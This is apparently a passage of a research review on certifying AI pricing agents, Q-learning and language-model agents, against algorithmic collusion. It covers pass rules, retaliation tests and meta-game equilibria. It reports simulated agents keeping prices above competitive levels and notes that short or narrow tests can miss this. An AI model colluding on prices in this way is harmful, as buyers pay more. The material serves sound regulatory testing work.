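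Agents may not reason this far back, and might keep prices high for most of the run and undercut only near the end. If two agents held Δ at 0.80 for 290 rounds and at 0 for the last ten, the average would be 0.77 over all 300 rounds but only 0.64 over the last 50. A firm that deploys a pricing agent usually has no end date planned, so announcing one in the test could make the agent look more competitive than it will be once deployed.

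Lee's prompt described the game as lasting "an unknown number of rounds", and the players studied by Luo and colleagues did not know when their game would end either. The prompt that Riemer and colleagues used did not mention an end. Withholding the length may become less effective if every test lasts 300 rounds, since future models could learn the number from published papers. A tester could instead run every market for 250 rounds and then stop it with a probability of 1 in 50 after each further round. The runs would average 300 rounds, and scoring only rounds 201 to 250 would keep their results comparable.

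### Rounds and calendar time

Experiments vary widely in length. Luo and colleagues say that Calvano and colleagues' programs took around 1.5 million rounds to learn, compared with about 850,000 for mid-range settings. They also describe earlier tests in which collusion faded when Q-learning programs were paired with unfamiliar partners, but returned after roughly 40,000 rounds.

| Rounds | Example | Time at one price change every 15 minutes |
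|---|---|---|
| 200 | Lee's language-model markets | 2 days |
| 300 | Fish and colleagues; Riemer and colleagues | 3 days |
| 2,000 | Longest language-model runs by Bichler and colleagues | 3 weeks |
| 40,000 | Return of collusion between unfamiliar Q-learning programs | 14 months |
| 100,000 | Training in the electricity markets | 2.9 years |
| 1.5 million | Early Q-learning | 43 years |
| 10 million | Slowest standard learners in Bichler and colleagues | 285 years |

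The range for standard learners is wide partly because they receive different information. Bichler and colleagues found that two algorithms that could calculate the profit from every possible price settled at competitive prices within 10,000 rounds. When both algorithms learned only from their own profits, markets took a median of 600,000 rounds. A tester can simulate that many rounds with little computing power for these algorithms, but not for a language model that needs a separate call for every price.

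A run of 300 rounds covers about three days of trading for a firm that changes prices every 15 minutes and about ten months for one that changes them daily. Three days is too short to include a weekly pattern in demand, which takes 672 rounds at 15-minute intervals. Riemer and colleagues suggest that predictable seasons make coordination easier, so leaving them out could make an agent look safer than it is. The agent's memory covers even less time. Lee's agents saw the last 20 rounds, or five hours at the same interval, and would have had to rely on their brief notes for anything earlier.

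For many language models, a few hundred rounds seem to be enough to reach a stable price. In Lee's 300-round pilot, the runs that settled did so within 200 rounds, and results for rounds 151 to 200 were nearly identical to those for rounds 251 to 300. Lee still did not stop runs early, because some changed course late.

Two runs by Bichler and colleagues, in their market with identical goods, show that a short test can mislead. In one, a language-model agent kept its price high against a fast-learning algorithm for about 200 rounds, then lowered it, and both prices fell to about 0.19. In the other, four language-model agents failed to sustain high prices at first, but from round 74 they all charged the maximum of 0.36. A test would have missed the fall if it had stopped at round 200, and the rise if it had stopped at round 70. These are single runs, so they don't show how common such changes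 are.

Once prices have settled, extra runs are more useful than extra rounds. Lee compared 50-round segments of the same run and found correlations in Δ of 0.75 to 0.99. With a correlation of 0.9, measuring four segments of each run instead of one reduces the variance of the average by less than 8%, while using four times as many runs reduces it by 75%.

### Starting prices, early rounds and continued learning

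An agent's final price can depend on its opening price. Riemer and colleagues started their agents near the competitive price, which shows whether agents raise prices by themselves. Lee's agents chose their own opening prices, and in some all-Gemini markets they started very high and never moved away from that price.

A firm that switches to an AI agent will usually start it at the prices its human managers charged, which may already be high. The tester should therefore also start some runs at the monopoly price to see whether the agents lower their prices. If the final price depends on the starting price, the certificate should state which starting prices the test covered.

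Researchers also count different rounds. Fish and colleagues and Lee measured only the last 50, while Riemer and colleagues averaged all 300. So the Δ of 0.44 for the small DeepSeek model and the 0.43 for GPT-5.2 are less comparable than they look. Suppose Δ climbs steadily from 0 to 0.80 over the first 100 rounds and then stays at 0.80. The average is 0.67 over the whole run and 0.80 over the last 50 rounds. The later figure is a better guide to a long deployment, but customers also pay the early prices, and a firm that often restarts its agent will repeat the early rounds. Both figures can be calculated from the same run, so reporting both requires no extra testing.

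Agents that keep learning are the hardest to cover with a short test. Freezing a Q-learning program makes the test repeatable but can hide the risk that the program will collude if it keeps learning. Luo and colleagues found that two frozen programs trained with other partners could earn less than the competitive profit when paired. If they had kept learning, they might have returned to collusion, as programs did after about 40,000 rounds in the earlier tests. A tester should therefore let such a program learn during the test for at least as many rounds as it will play before its next certificate.

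A language model's parameters usually stay fixed during deployment, but its notes and price history keep changing. Luo and colleagues found that language-model agents with a more collusive history tended to keep or resume colluding, even after a rival had exploited them. A test that starts with empty notes may therefore not show how the agent will behave after months in the market. The tester could save the notes and history from a long run, start a new test with them, and compare the agent's prices with those of a copy that starts without them.

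## Pass and fail by prices and profits

After a market test, the tester needs a rule that turns the resulting prices and profits into a pass or a fail. The simplest rule is to pass the agent if its average profit index, Δ, is at most some ceiling, say 0.25. This makes sense if the worry is that firms will earn too much, but it misses firms that charge so much that their own profits fall.

### How a low profit index can hide a high price

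In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the small DeepSeek model had a Δ of 0.44 and a price index of 0.43 when prompted simply to maximise profit. When it was also told to avoid collusion, Δ fell to 0.19, but the average price rose to 1.900, which gives a price index of 0.94, and sales were below the monopoly level. Under the ceiling on Δ, the first configuration would fail and the second would pass, even though the second charged buyers more.

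The second Δ is uncertain with only 20 runs, and its 95% confidence interval is about −0.10 to 0.47. The evidence that the price is high is much clearer, because the price's interval of 1.72 to 2.08 is well above the competitive level.

Part of the explanation is that two very different prices, one below the monopoly price and one above it, can produce the same Δ. The demand formula gives these results when both firms charge one steady price:

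| Steady price | Price index | Δ | Consumer surplus per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 71.5 |
| 1.669 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 53.6 |
| 1.900 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 34.6 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 32.7 |
| 2.350 | 1.94 | 0.00 | 10.0 |

Two agents that held their prices at 1.900 would therefore have a Δ of almost 1. The observed 0.19 means that prices varied a lot between firms, rounds or runs. For example, if half the runs ended at 1.473 and half at 2.327, the average price would be 1.900 and the average Δ only 0.04.

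The close match between the two indices under the plain prompt is also partly coincidence. A steady price of 1.669 would give a Δ of 0.63, but variation in prices lowered the actual Δ to 0.44. Similar averages for the two indices don't show that prices were stable, so the tester should look at both indices for each run.

### Measuring the effect on buyers

Consumer surplus measures the harm to buyers more directly. In the usual market with two firms, it is

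consumer surplus = 100 × μ × ln[exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Consumer surplus keeps falling as prices rise past the monopoly price. Unlike a simple average of the firms' prices, it also gives little weight to a price that almost nobody pays. Suppose one firm charges 1.473 and the other 3.00. The average is 2.24, well above the monopoly price, but 89 of the 100 potential customers buy the cheaper product. Consumer surplus is 55.6, compared with about 14 if both firms charged 2.24.

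The calculation is unnecessary when buyers buy the same amount at any price, because a price increase then only transfers money from buyers to sellers. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) uses such a market.

Lee rescales consumer surplus so that 0 is its level at the monopoly price and 1 its level at the competitive price. Five of Lee's 11 four-firm markets had an average Δ below 0.25 and would pass the ceiling:

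| Firms in the market | Δ | Consumer-surplus index | Bad runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.76 | 5 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | −0.11 | 18 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 0.85 | 6 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.91 | 6 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.94 | 3 |

The last column counts runs that ended with a Δ of at least 0.60 or an average price more than 0.30 above the monopoly price. The all-GPT market and the mixed GPT and DeepSeek market had nearly the same Δ. Yet buyers in the all-GPT market did slightly worse on average than they would have at the monopoly price, while buyers in the mixed market got most of the benefit of competition.

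Consumer surplus also has a weakness, because it rewards prices too low to last. In two of the 20 runs with GPT and DeepSeek, the average price was below the cost of the product. To catch such prices, it seems better to set a lower limit at cost than to fail any agent whose price is too far from the competitive price in either direction. A firm that sells below cost is either making a mistake or trying to drive out a rival, but a price between cost and the competitive price can be harmless. For example, when the prompt asked the small DeepSeek model to minimise the market price, it charged 1.318, which was good for buyers and still left a margin over the cost of 1. A symmetric rule would treat that price like one of 1.628, which is equally far above the competitive price.

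Convergence is a poor pass criterion because Lee's all-Gemini markets sometimes settled far above the monopoly price. It is still worth reporting, as it helps testers judge whether the last rounds of a run are a good guide to later ones.

### When runs fall into clusters

An average across runs can differ from the result of every run. In Lee's all-DeepSeek market, half the runs ended at prices between 1.21 and 1.43 and the other half between 1.6 and 2.2, so no run ended at the average price of 1.51. The average Δ of 0.24 similarly combines ten runs near or below the competitive profit, five near the monopoly profit and five in between.

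The average is still the right figure for estimating total profits across many markets. But each group of customers experiences only one outcome, and a quarter of these runs went badly for them. The median doesn't solve the problem, because it was 0.13 here and would have been no higher if the five worst runs had been even worse.

Very low profits in some runs can also cancel out high profits in others when the runs are averaged. The market with one of each model had an average Δ of 0.02, although Δ was above 0.15 in half its runs. A pass rule should therefore limit the share of runs with high Δ as well as the average Δ.

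### Where the limit should come from

The strictest standard is the competitive level (Δ = 0), with some allowance for measurement error. GPT-5.4 met this standard when prompted to avoid collusion. However, real firms often price above this level even without software, so an agent that would lower prices could fail the test.

**The level that people reach** is an alternative benchmark, which requires only that automation leave buyers no worse off than human pricing does. To apply it, the tester needs to know how people price in the same market, and laboratory experiments show that this varies widely.

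In the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, pairs of online participants used a dashboard modelled on commercial tools to choose rules for a pricing program. The programs then competed for 50 rounds. The competitive price was 2 and the price that maximised joint profit was 10.

| Who chose the rules | Average market price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| People with the basic dashboard | 3.43 | 0.18 |
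| People who also saw a warning about price wars | 4.13 | 0.27 |
| People who also saw a one-click cooperative strategy | 5.28 | 0.41 |
| Mixed pairs of language models | 3.55 | 0.19 |
| Pairs of language models with reasoning switched on | 5.20 | 0.40 |

The three groups of people differed only in their dashboards, but the reasoning models would fail if the limit came from the first group and pass if it came from the third.

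Collusion also depends on the number of firms. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and trained Q-learning programs in the same market. With two firms, markets run entirely by programs were always more collusive than markets run by people. With three firms, a single program made the market more competitive than an all-human one, but prices could exceed the all-human level when most firms used programs, especially if the people were inexperienced.

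In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared people with Q-learning programs in a game with only two choices, like the booksellers' game. People cooperated more than the programs in all 12 versions of the game, and significantly more in eight. Programs made to explore more cooperated more than people in versions where the rewards for cooperation were very high and future rounds counted heavily. A human baseline is therefore valid only for the market where it was measured, and even there the participants are rarely professional pricing managers.

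**The level of the tool being replaced** is easier to measure, because the tester can run the old tool in the same simulated market. This comparison addresses whether buyers would gain or lose from the switch. But a bad tool sets a lenient standard for its successor, and if each new version may raise Δ by 0.05, five upgrades can raise it by 0.25. A firm should therefore have to meet a fixed limit as well.

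### The competitive price outside a simulation

All these indices depend on the competitive price, which is known exactly only in a simulation. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) points out that real sellers usually know little about their competitors' costs or about demand at different prices. A regulator has to estimate both the costs and the demand.

Small errors in these estimates can change the result. Suppose two firms charge 1.613. If μ, the measure of product differences, is 0.25, the price index is 0.31 and the firms look somewhat collusive. If μ is really 0.35, 1.613 is the competitive price. Uncertainty about μ also affects the test itself, because the simulated market has to resemble the one in which the firm will use the agent. If μ is hard to estimate, the tester should run the test with several plausible values.

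### Why the rule should apply to the whole market

Buyers face every firm's prices, so the tester should calculate consumer surplus and Δ for the whole market. The tested agent's own profit can be misleading. Normann and Sternberg (2022) found that prices in three-firm laboratory markets were higher when one firm used a simple reciprocal algorithm than when people ran all three. The firm with the algorithm earned less than its rivals, so the algorithm could have passed a test that capped only its own profit, even though it raised prices. Lee's Gemini agents had a similar effect when they shared a market with DeepSeek.

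*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in auctions, checks that examine each agent's bids separately can miss harm that comes from the dependence between agents.

### A sample pass rule

The following rule combines these measures. It applies separately to each combination of prompt, opponents and market conditions, with 20 runs each, scored over the last 50 rounds:

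1. **Competence:** without a rival, the agent earns at least 80% of the highest possible profit. Otherwise the test gives no result.
2. **Average outcome:** the consumer-surplus index averages at least 0.80. Any run above 1 counts as 1, so that very cheap runs can't cancel expensive ones.
3. **Bad runs:** no more than two runs have a Δ of 0.60 or higher, or an average price above the monopoly price.
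4. **Prices below cost:** no more than two runs have an average price below cost.

In the usual two-firm market, an index of 0.80 corresponds to a steady price of about 1.556, or a price index of 0.18. That happens to match the result for people with the basic dashboard, but the two markets are too different for this to justify the limit. The limits are a matter of judgement, and a regulator could reasonably choose stricter ones.

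The small DeepSeek model would get no result, because it earned only about 72% of the highest possible profit without a rival. GPT-5.4 with the instruction to avoid collusion would probably pass if it met the competence condition, since its prices stayed close to the competitive level. With the plain prompt, its average price of 1.554 is almost exactly at the limit. All five of Lee's markets that passed the profit ceiling would fail, because each had at least three bad runs.

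The rule would still **wrongly pass** some agents:

- Two agents that hold their prices at 1.55 in every run pass, even though they capture more than a quarter of the extra profit that a monopolist could make.
- An agent that reaches near-monopoly prices in one run out of ten also passes. If firms used it in 1,000 separate local markets, buyers in about 100 of them could face such prices.
- An agent can pass because an erratic opponent keeps prices low, then charge more once that opponent's vendor replaces it with a steadier model.

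Judging agents by prices and profits would also wrongly fail some of them. An agent with a consumer-surplus index of 0.75 would fail even if it were replacing a tool with an index of only 0.50. An agent that competes well can fail because an opponent keeps the market price high.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with a trained algorithm that would clearly fail in self-play, because it charges the monopoly price against a copy of itself. In one version, participants could let the algorithm set their prices, and in the other they could take its advice or override it. Between 45% and 86% adopted it, depending on the version and the stage of the experiment. By the last of five games, prices in both versions were lower than in markets where nobody had the algorithm, partly because people undercut its prices or overrode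 its advice.

Giving this algorithm a failing grade would have been a mistake in those markets. But in the first game, prices were higher when participants could hand over control completely to the algorithm than when they had no algorithm. If every firm bought the algorithm and left it running, the self-play result would be the better guide. Before choosing which markets count towards the pass or fail decision, the tester needs to know how firms will use the agent, including whether their staff can override it.

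## Testing whether retaliation keeps prices high

A rule based on prices and profits fails an agent whenever prices in its market are too high. Before calling the agent collusive, some economists also want to know whether retaliation or just bad learning keeps prices high. Calvano and colleagues consider bad learning the lesser worry, since a firm would soon drop software that misses easy profits. They therefore designed a test to distinguish retaliation from bad learning in their Q-learning programs.

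### Forcing a price cut

The impulse-response test starts once a pair of agents has finished training and its prices have settled:

1. For one round, the tester forces one agent to charge whatever price would earn it the most in that round, given its rival's last price. The rival follows its learned strategy.
2. From the next round, both agents choose their own prices again, and the tester records them until they settle.
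3. The tester adds up the forced agent's discounted profits and compares them with what it would have earned without the cut.

If the rival responds by cutting its own price, and the agent that was forced to cut first ends up worse off, the tester has apparently observed a punishment.

Calvano and colleagues found that a forced price cut set off a price war in most of their 1,000 sessions, usually ending within five to seven rounds. The cut lowered the agent's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, and by 3 to 4% on average. When the forced cut was small, both programs then charged even less than the forced price. They argue that this is exactly what punishment would look like, because a system simply drifting back to its earlier prices would not first move further away from them.

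Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, constructed a counterexample with only two prices, the competitive one (low) and the monopoly one (high). Firm 1 prices low only if, in the previous round, it priced low and firm 2 priced high. Firm 2 prices low only if, in the previous round, it priced high and firm 1 priced low. The test on firm 1 then goes as follows:

| Round | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 1's profit |
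|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | High | 33.75 |
| 1 | Low (forced) | High | 36.79 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 22.29 |
| 3 | High | High | 33.75 |

Firm 1 gains about 3 in round 1 and loses about 11.5 in round 2, so firm 2 seems to have punished the cut. But firm 1's rule never retaliates, so firm 2 could undercut in every round and earn 36.79 each time. It charges the high price only because its strategy is poor. Forcing firm 2 to cut its price as well would have revealed this. But with 15 prices and deviations that last several rounds, there are far too many possibilities to try one by one.

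The same researchers trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning programs to choose between these two prices. By the end, both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, but only about 43% of the pairs had learned strategies in which each firm retaliates and neither can gain by changing its strategy. Many of the high prices therefore had some other cause.

The test also gives mixed results for faster learning methods. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained pairs of neural-network agents for 50,000 rounds, after which Δ averaged about 0.30. The forced cut was unprofitable in only 36% of the tests, though in the others it rarely gained more than 1%. Earlier in training, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of the cuts were unprofitable. An unprofitable cut is therefore weak evidence of collusion unless prices are also high. The result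 depends on the tester's choice of discount factor, too.

### The 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the impulse-response test on their 1,024 trained pairs, then ran further tests on the same frozen agents.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one agent to cut its price for a round | The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut lost money in 946 |
| Force one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs |
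| Pair each agent with a script that cooperates until undercut, then prices competitively forever | 1,577 of 2,048 agents undercut it within four rounds |
| Calculate the most profitable strategy against each agent's partner | It earned 17.5% more on average |
| Pair agents from separate training runs | The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 |

The first row confirms the original finding pair by pair, so the price war is not an artifact of averaging. The second row makes the price war harder to interpret as punishment for undercutting. A firm that raises its price loses customers to its rival, but the rival still cut its own price from about 1.78 to 1.51. Epivent and Lambin reported the same reaction in 2024. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that this reaction could still be punishment, because under a strict rule, a firm could punish any departure from the usual price.

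Their main argument concerns the return to high prices. Each agent looks only at the last two prices, so a frozen pair follows a fixed path from each of the 225 possible situations. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 paths lead to the same final price or repeating cycle of prices, so prices in these pairs would recover after any disturbance. Even pairs with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs, although the random pairs took about 14 rounds instead of five.

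Calvano and colleagues also found that 92% of their sessions returned from every starting point, and saw this as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation. The audit weakens their point about prices falling further after a small cut. Prices also dipped after a forced increase, so a dip on the way back doesn't have to be a response to undercutting.

The 17.5% comes from dynamic programming, which finds the best price in every situation by accounting for all later consequences. This is possible because the partner is frozen and its reply to every pair of prices is known. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already using a best strategy against their partner, and both agents were doing so in only one pair. Retaliation thus makes a one-round price cut unprofitable but leaves better plans available. The agents don't discover these plans because they have stopped trying random prices.

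This is a demanding standard, because no real firm knows its rival's complete strategy. The figure also depends on training. The main group trained for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts. When the researchers retrained five pairs until their strategies stopped changing, as in the original experiment, the average gain fell to 10.4%.

Even that is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues, who found that agents lost only 0.2% on average by not playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only one-step changes. But Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as the best response to the rival's strategy, which should include longer plans. Running both calculations on the same pairs of agents would settle this.

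The wider dispute over genuine and mistaken collusion is also unresolved. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that firms using Q-learning can sustain supracompetitive prices with or without punishment, depending on the conditions. The June 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm, and that competition agencies have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms that aren't designed to collude.

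### Pairing agents with strangers

The last row of the audit table shows the result of a stranger test, which pairs agents that didn't train together. If an agent had learned a general strategy for keeping prices high, some of it should work with a new partner. Across 2,000 random pairings of frozen agents, the price index fell by 80%. It fell just as far when both agents had settled on the same price with their original partners, so different target prices alone don't explain the drop. The agents had learned different responses to other prices.

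Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had already found this on a grid of 20 prices, where agents that had stopped learning priced competitively on average against rivals they hadn't trained with. They attribute it to overfitting, meaning that each agent had learned the quirks of one particular rival instead of a strategy that works more widely. Two of their pairs settled on the same high price but followed different paths back to it after a forced price cut.

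When Calvano and colleagues gave their programs new partners, they left learning on and switched off only the random trials. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then rose again. The programs settled at a somewhat lower Δ than before, in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that continued learning restored much of the collusion, but they considered this recovery too slow for a real market.

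The frozen test shows how an agent behaves when it enters a new market, while the test with learning on shows how the market may change afterward. A tester should choose between them based on how firms will use the product. If each firm trains its agent separately and freezes it before deployment, the relevant result is the one with agents it didn't train with. If a vendor trains agents together and supplies them to competing firms, the result for the original pair matters more.

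A high price among strangers doesn't prove retaliation either. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained another set of agents that saw only their own last price. In markets with higher costs, these agents learned to earn high profits and kept earning them with strangers. They couldn't have been punishing undercutting, because they couldn't see it. Such an agent could harm buyers more than one that depends on a familiar partner, since it can keep prices high in any market where its rivals use similar software.

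### Verdict, remedy and liability

A test that failed agents only when there was evidence of punishment would pass some agents that harm buyers. Frick reports that another learning method, proximal policy optimisation, reached a Δ above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds by pricing high whatever its rival did. This agent would pass the test, although any reasonable price limit would reject its prices.

The test could also mistake competition for cooperation. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) counts a case as supporting cooperation if the rival lowers its price within five rounds of a forced cut. An agent that competes hard would often do the same, because matching a rival's lower price is ordinary competition.

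Some argue that agents should be judged by outcomes alone, because buyers pay the same price whatever sustains it. Harrington once insisted that collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment, but he has moved closer to this view. In 2024, he and three co-authors proposed calling any supracompetitive outcome algorithmic collusion if learning algorithms produce it without human design. Fish and colleagues adopt this definition.

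The outcome-based view is stronger for decisions about certificates. The best counterargument is that high prices that result from mistakes may not last, because a more capable rival could profit by undercutting them. A tester can check this by including such a rival in the opponent population.

The cause of high prices matters more when an authority has to decide how to respond to them. If agents retaliate, hiding rivals' prices or delaying access to them could make undercutting profitable. If an agent has learned badly, retraining it against a rival that undercuts may be enough. If coordination exists only within a particular pair of agents, retraining one of them or bringing in a new firm would disrupt it, though agents that are still learning could rebuild it. In the electricity market where Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attributed high prices to the grid alone, replacing the software might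 achieve little.

How agents keep prices high also affects liability. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that a pair's behaviour is harder to treat as something like an agreement if there is no retaliation strategy. Harrington's proposed ban on collusive pricing rules would face a similar problem if neither agent follows such a rule outside the pair.

### Repeating the tests on language models

Much of this toolkit also works for language-model agents, because a tester can save a run at any round, change one thing and continue from there. Fish and colleagues did this to replace agents' plans. For an impulse-response test, the tester would save the price history and both agents' notes after prices have settled, then continue with a forced cut, a forced rise or no change. Because the models' answers vary, each version needs many repetitions. With two agents and 20 continuations of 20 rounds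 for each of the three versions, one saved point takes 2,400 model calls. Testing one saved point from each of 20 runs takes 48,000 calls, four times as many as the original 300-round runs.

Fish and colleagues analysed how their GPT-4 agents responded to each other's ordinary price changes, but did not force any changes. An agent's prices tended to follow its rival's, whether low or high, over the next several rounds, with the effect fading over time. The response was stronger with the profit prompt, which also produced the higher prices.

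This pattern is consistent with reward and punishment, and it differs from the Q-learning programs' tendency to cut prices after a rival raises them. But an agent that partly copies its rival would produce much the same pattern. A scripted rival that cuts its price for one round and then returns to the old price would help distinguish the two explanations. An agent that merely copies the last price would return to the old price one round after the script does, so an agent that stays low for several rounds is doing more than copying the last price.

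A stranger test needs to be adapted for language-model agents, because they usually share the history in their prompts and notes rather than joint training. The tester could take one agent from each of two separate runs and put both in the same market with their notes and histories intact. If prices fell, the coordination would have depended on the shared history. If prices stayed high, the agents could keep them up with an unfamiliar partner.

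The exact calculation of the best deviation doesn't work for a language model, because the model can face too many histories and may answer the same prompt differently each time. The tester can only try a range of plans, such as undercutting for one round, for ten rounds or until the rival responds. If a plan earns more than keeping the price high, retaliation doesn't fully protect the high price. If none does, the tester may still have missed a plan that would.

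## Judging an agent by the equilibrium among strategies

A test against fixed opponents shows what would happen if firms deployed those opponents, but not whether firms would deploy them. A firm that keeps losing profit to its rival's software will look for something better. An agent could price high against a copy of itself and still do little harm in practice, because every firm that tried it would soon replace it. To find out which agents firms would choose, the tester has to treat the choice of software as a game, which researchers call a meta-game. Each firm picks an agent, and the firm's payoff is the profit that agent earns.

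### From simulations to an equilibrium

The usual method for such problems is empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which the payoffs come from simulations instead of a formula. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace more than 20 years of its use in auctions, trading competitions and other games too complicated to solve on paper. For pricing agents, it works as follows:

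1. List the strategies that firms might deploy.
2. Simulate every pairing many times, including each strategy against itself.
3. Enter each strategy's average profit from each pairing in a payoff table.
4. Find the equilibria, which are the combinations where no firm would earn more by switching to another strategy on the list. An equilibrium can be a mix, in which firms choose between several strategies with certain probabilities.
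5. Look up the prices in the simulations that make up each equilibrium.

Suppose two firms can each use an old tool or a new agent. In this invented example, each cell gives the firm's own profit per round and the average market price:

| | Rival uses old tool | Rival uses new agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses old tool** | Profit 23, price 1.50 | Profit 35, price 1.69 |
| **Firm uses new agent** | Profit 22, price 1.69 | Profit 33, price 1.80 |

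A firm earns more with the old tool whichever tool its rival uses (23 instead of 22, or 35 instead of 33), so both firms keep it and the price stays at 1.50. Self-play would have shown only the new agent's price of 1.80.

Now suppose the new agent responds to price cuts faster, so that the old tool earns only 30 against it. If the rival uses the new agent, the firm earns more by using it too. There are two equilibria in which both firms make the same choice, one at 1.50 and one at 1.80. If q is the probability that the rival uses the new agent, a firm expects to earn 22 + 11q with the new agent and 23 + 7q with the old tool. The new agent is the better choice when q exceeds 0.25.

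### Ten ways to deploy a Q-learning program

In a paper for the May 2026 AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Luo and colleagues used this method to see whether profit-seeking firms would choose collusive software. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs in the usual two-firm market and gave each program two scores. The first was its long-run profit with its training partner, and the second was its long-run profit against the rival strategy that did best against it, which measures how well the program resists exploitation.

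They then picked out three groups:

- **Less collusive programs** were in the bottom third for profit with their partner and the middle third for resistance to exploitation.
- **Naively collusive programs** were in the top third with their partner but the bottom third for resistance.
- **Robustly collusive programs** were in the top third on both.

The programs kept learning after deployment, so the researchers combined each group with a fast, medium or slow learning rate (0.5, 0.05 or 0.005). They added a fast learner that started from a random table, which made ten strategies. They ran 4,000 simulations for each pairing. Each simulation lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three and a half months if prices change every 15 minutes. They never paired programs that had trained together, so no result depended on shared training.

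To measure how unattractive a strategy is to firms, they calculated its regret against the equilibrium mix:

regret = average profit of the mix against itself − average profit of the strategy against the mix

Regret measures the profit a firm loses by using a strategy, not the harm to buyers. A strategy in the equilibrium mix has zero regret. The less collusive programs with the slow learning rate had the highest regret, about 11% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

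With equal costs of 1, Luo and colleagues highlight two equilibria. In one, both firms use naively collusive programs that learn fast, and Δ reaches about 0.70. The other is a mix of these programs and robustly collusive ones, with a Δ of about 0.50. Both figures are running averages over 100 rounds. Profits over the whole run, including the early rounds, imply lower values:

| Costs | Rounds | Strategies in equilibrium | Approximate Δ over the whole run |
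|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10,000 | Naively collusive, fast | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 10,000 | 49% naively collusive, 51% robustly collusive | 0.4 |
| 1 and 1 | 3,000 | 83% robustly collusive, 17% less collusive | 0.2 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 10,000 | About half robustly collusive, the rest split between the other two groups | 0.2 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 10,000 | Firm with cost 1: robustly or naively collusive; firm with cost 0.8: less collusive | 0.3 |

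Shorter play leaves less time to adapt, so firms prefer programs that resist exploitation from the start. Lower costs for both firms make undercutting more profitable, so they again choose more cautious programs.

The paper concludes that collusion no longer persists when the firms' costs are unequal, because the lower-cost firm would rather compete. Its profit figures support a weaker conclusion, since the firms' combined profit was still about a quarter of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had found a Δ of about 0.76 with a larger cost difference, but they gave both firms' programs identical settings.

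### Bandit algorithms and language models

The researchers repeated the exercise with upper confidence bound (UCB) programs. A UCB program is a bandit algorithm that takes each price's average profit so far, adds a bonus for rarely tried prices, and chooses the price with the highest total. The equilibrium was an even split between naively and robustly collusive UCB programs, with profits about two-thirds of the way to the monopoly level. Bichler and colleagues also found that UCB programs kept prices near the ceiling in self-play, even with identical goods.

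For language models, Luo and colleagues mainly used GPT-5 mini and varied two parts of the prompt: a strategic hint and a history of earlier play. To save money, they limited each game to four possible prices and 50 rounds. Without a hint or a history, the agent set prices close to the competitive level when it played against itself.

The equilibrium consisted of two other versions. One had a history of playing a rival that copied its last move, and a hint to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. The other had a history of playing a robustly collusive Q-learning program, and no hint. When paired, both earned a Δ of about 0.76.

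Each pairing had only 40 runs, so the exact mix is uncertain, but most other pairings earned far less. A tester who listed only the model and its instructions would have missed this equilibrium, because it depended on the histories.

### Failing an agent that shifts the equilibrium

A tester could use this method to set a pass criterion. The tester finds the equilibrium among the agents that firms already use, adds the agent under test, and finds the equilibrium again. The agent fails if the equilibrium price rises by more than a set margin. Wellman and colleagues describe a precedent, a study of market manipulation that compared equilibria in a simulated financial market with and without a manipulator.

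The old equilibrium remains an equilibrium unless the new agent earns more against the old mix of strategies than the mix earns against itself. Checking this takes only simulations of the new agent against the strategies in that mix. But a second equilibrium can appear even when the old one remains, as in the invented example, so the tester also needs to simulate the new agent's other pairings.

#### Several equilibria

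When there are several equilibria, the tester needs a rule for choosing among them. Luo and colleagues calculate regret against the equilibrium that spreads its weight most evenly over the strategies. This is a reasonable convention for ranking strategies, but a regulator has no particular reason to expect the market to reach that equilibrium.

It seems better to start from the software that firms use today and simulate firms switching to whatever software earns them more. In the invented example, the new agent spreads only if more than a quarter of firms adopt it at about the same time. A large vendor could make that happen by including the agent in a software update. The tester could then judge the agent by the highest-priced equilibrium that the market could plausibly reach.

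#### The list of strategies

An equilibrium is stable only against the strategies included in the analysis. In a separate analysis by Luo and colleagues, with only the two more collusive groups and a finer range of learning rates, firms in equilibrium would choose robustly collusive programs instead of naively collusive ones. Prices were still supracompetitive, with a Δ of about 0.40.

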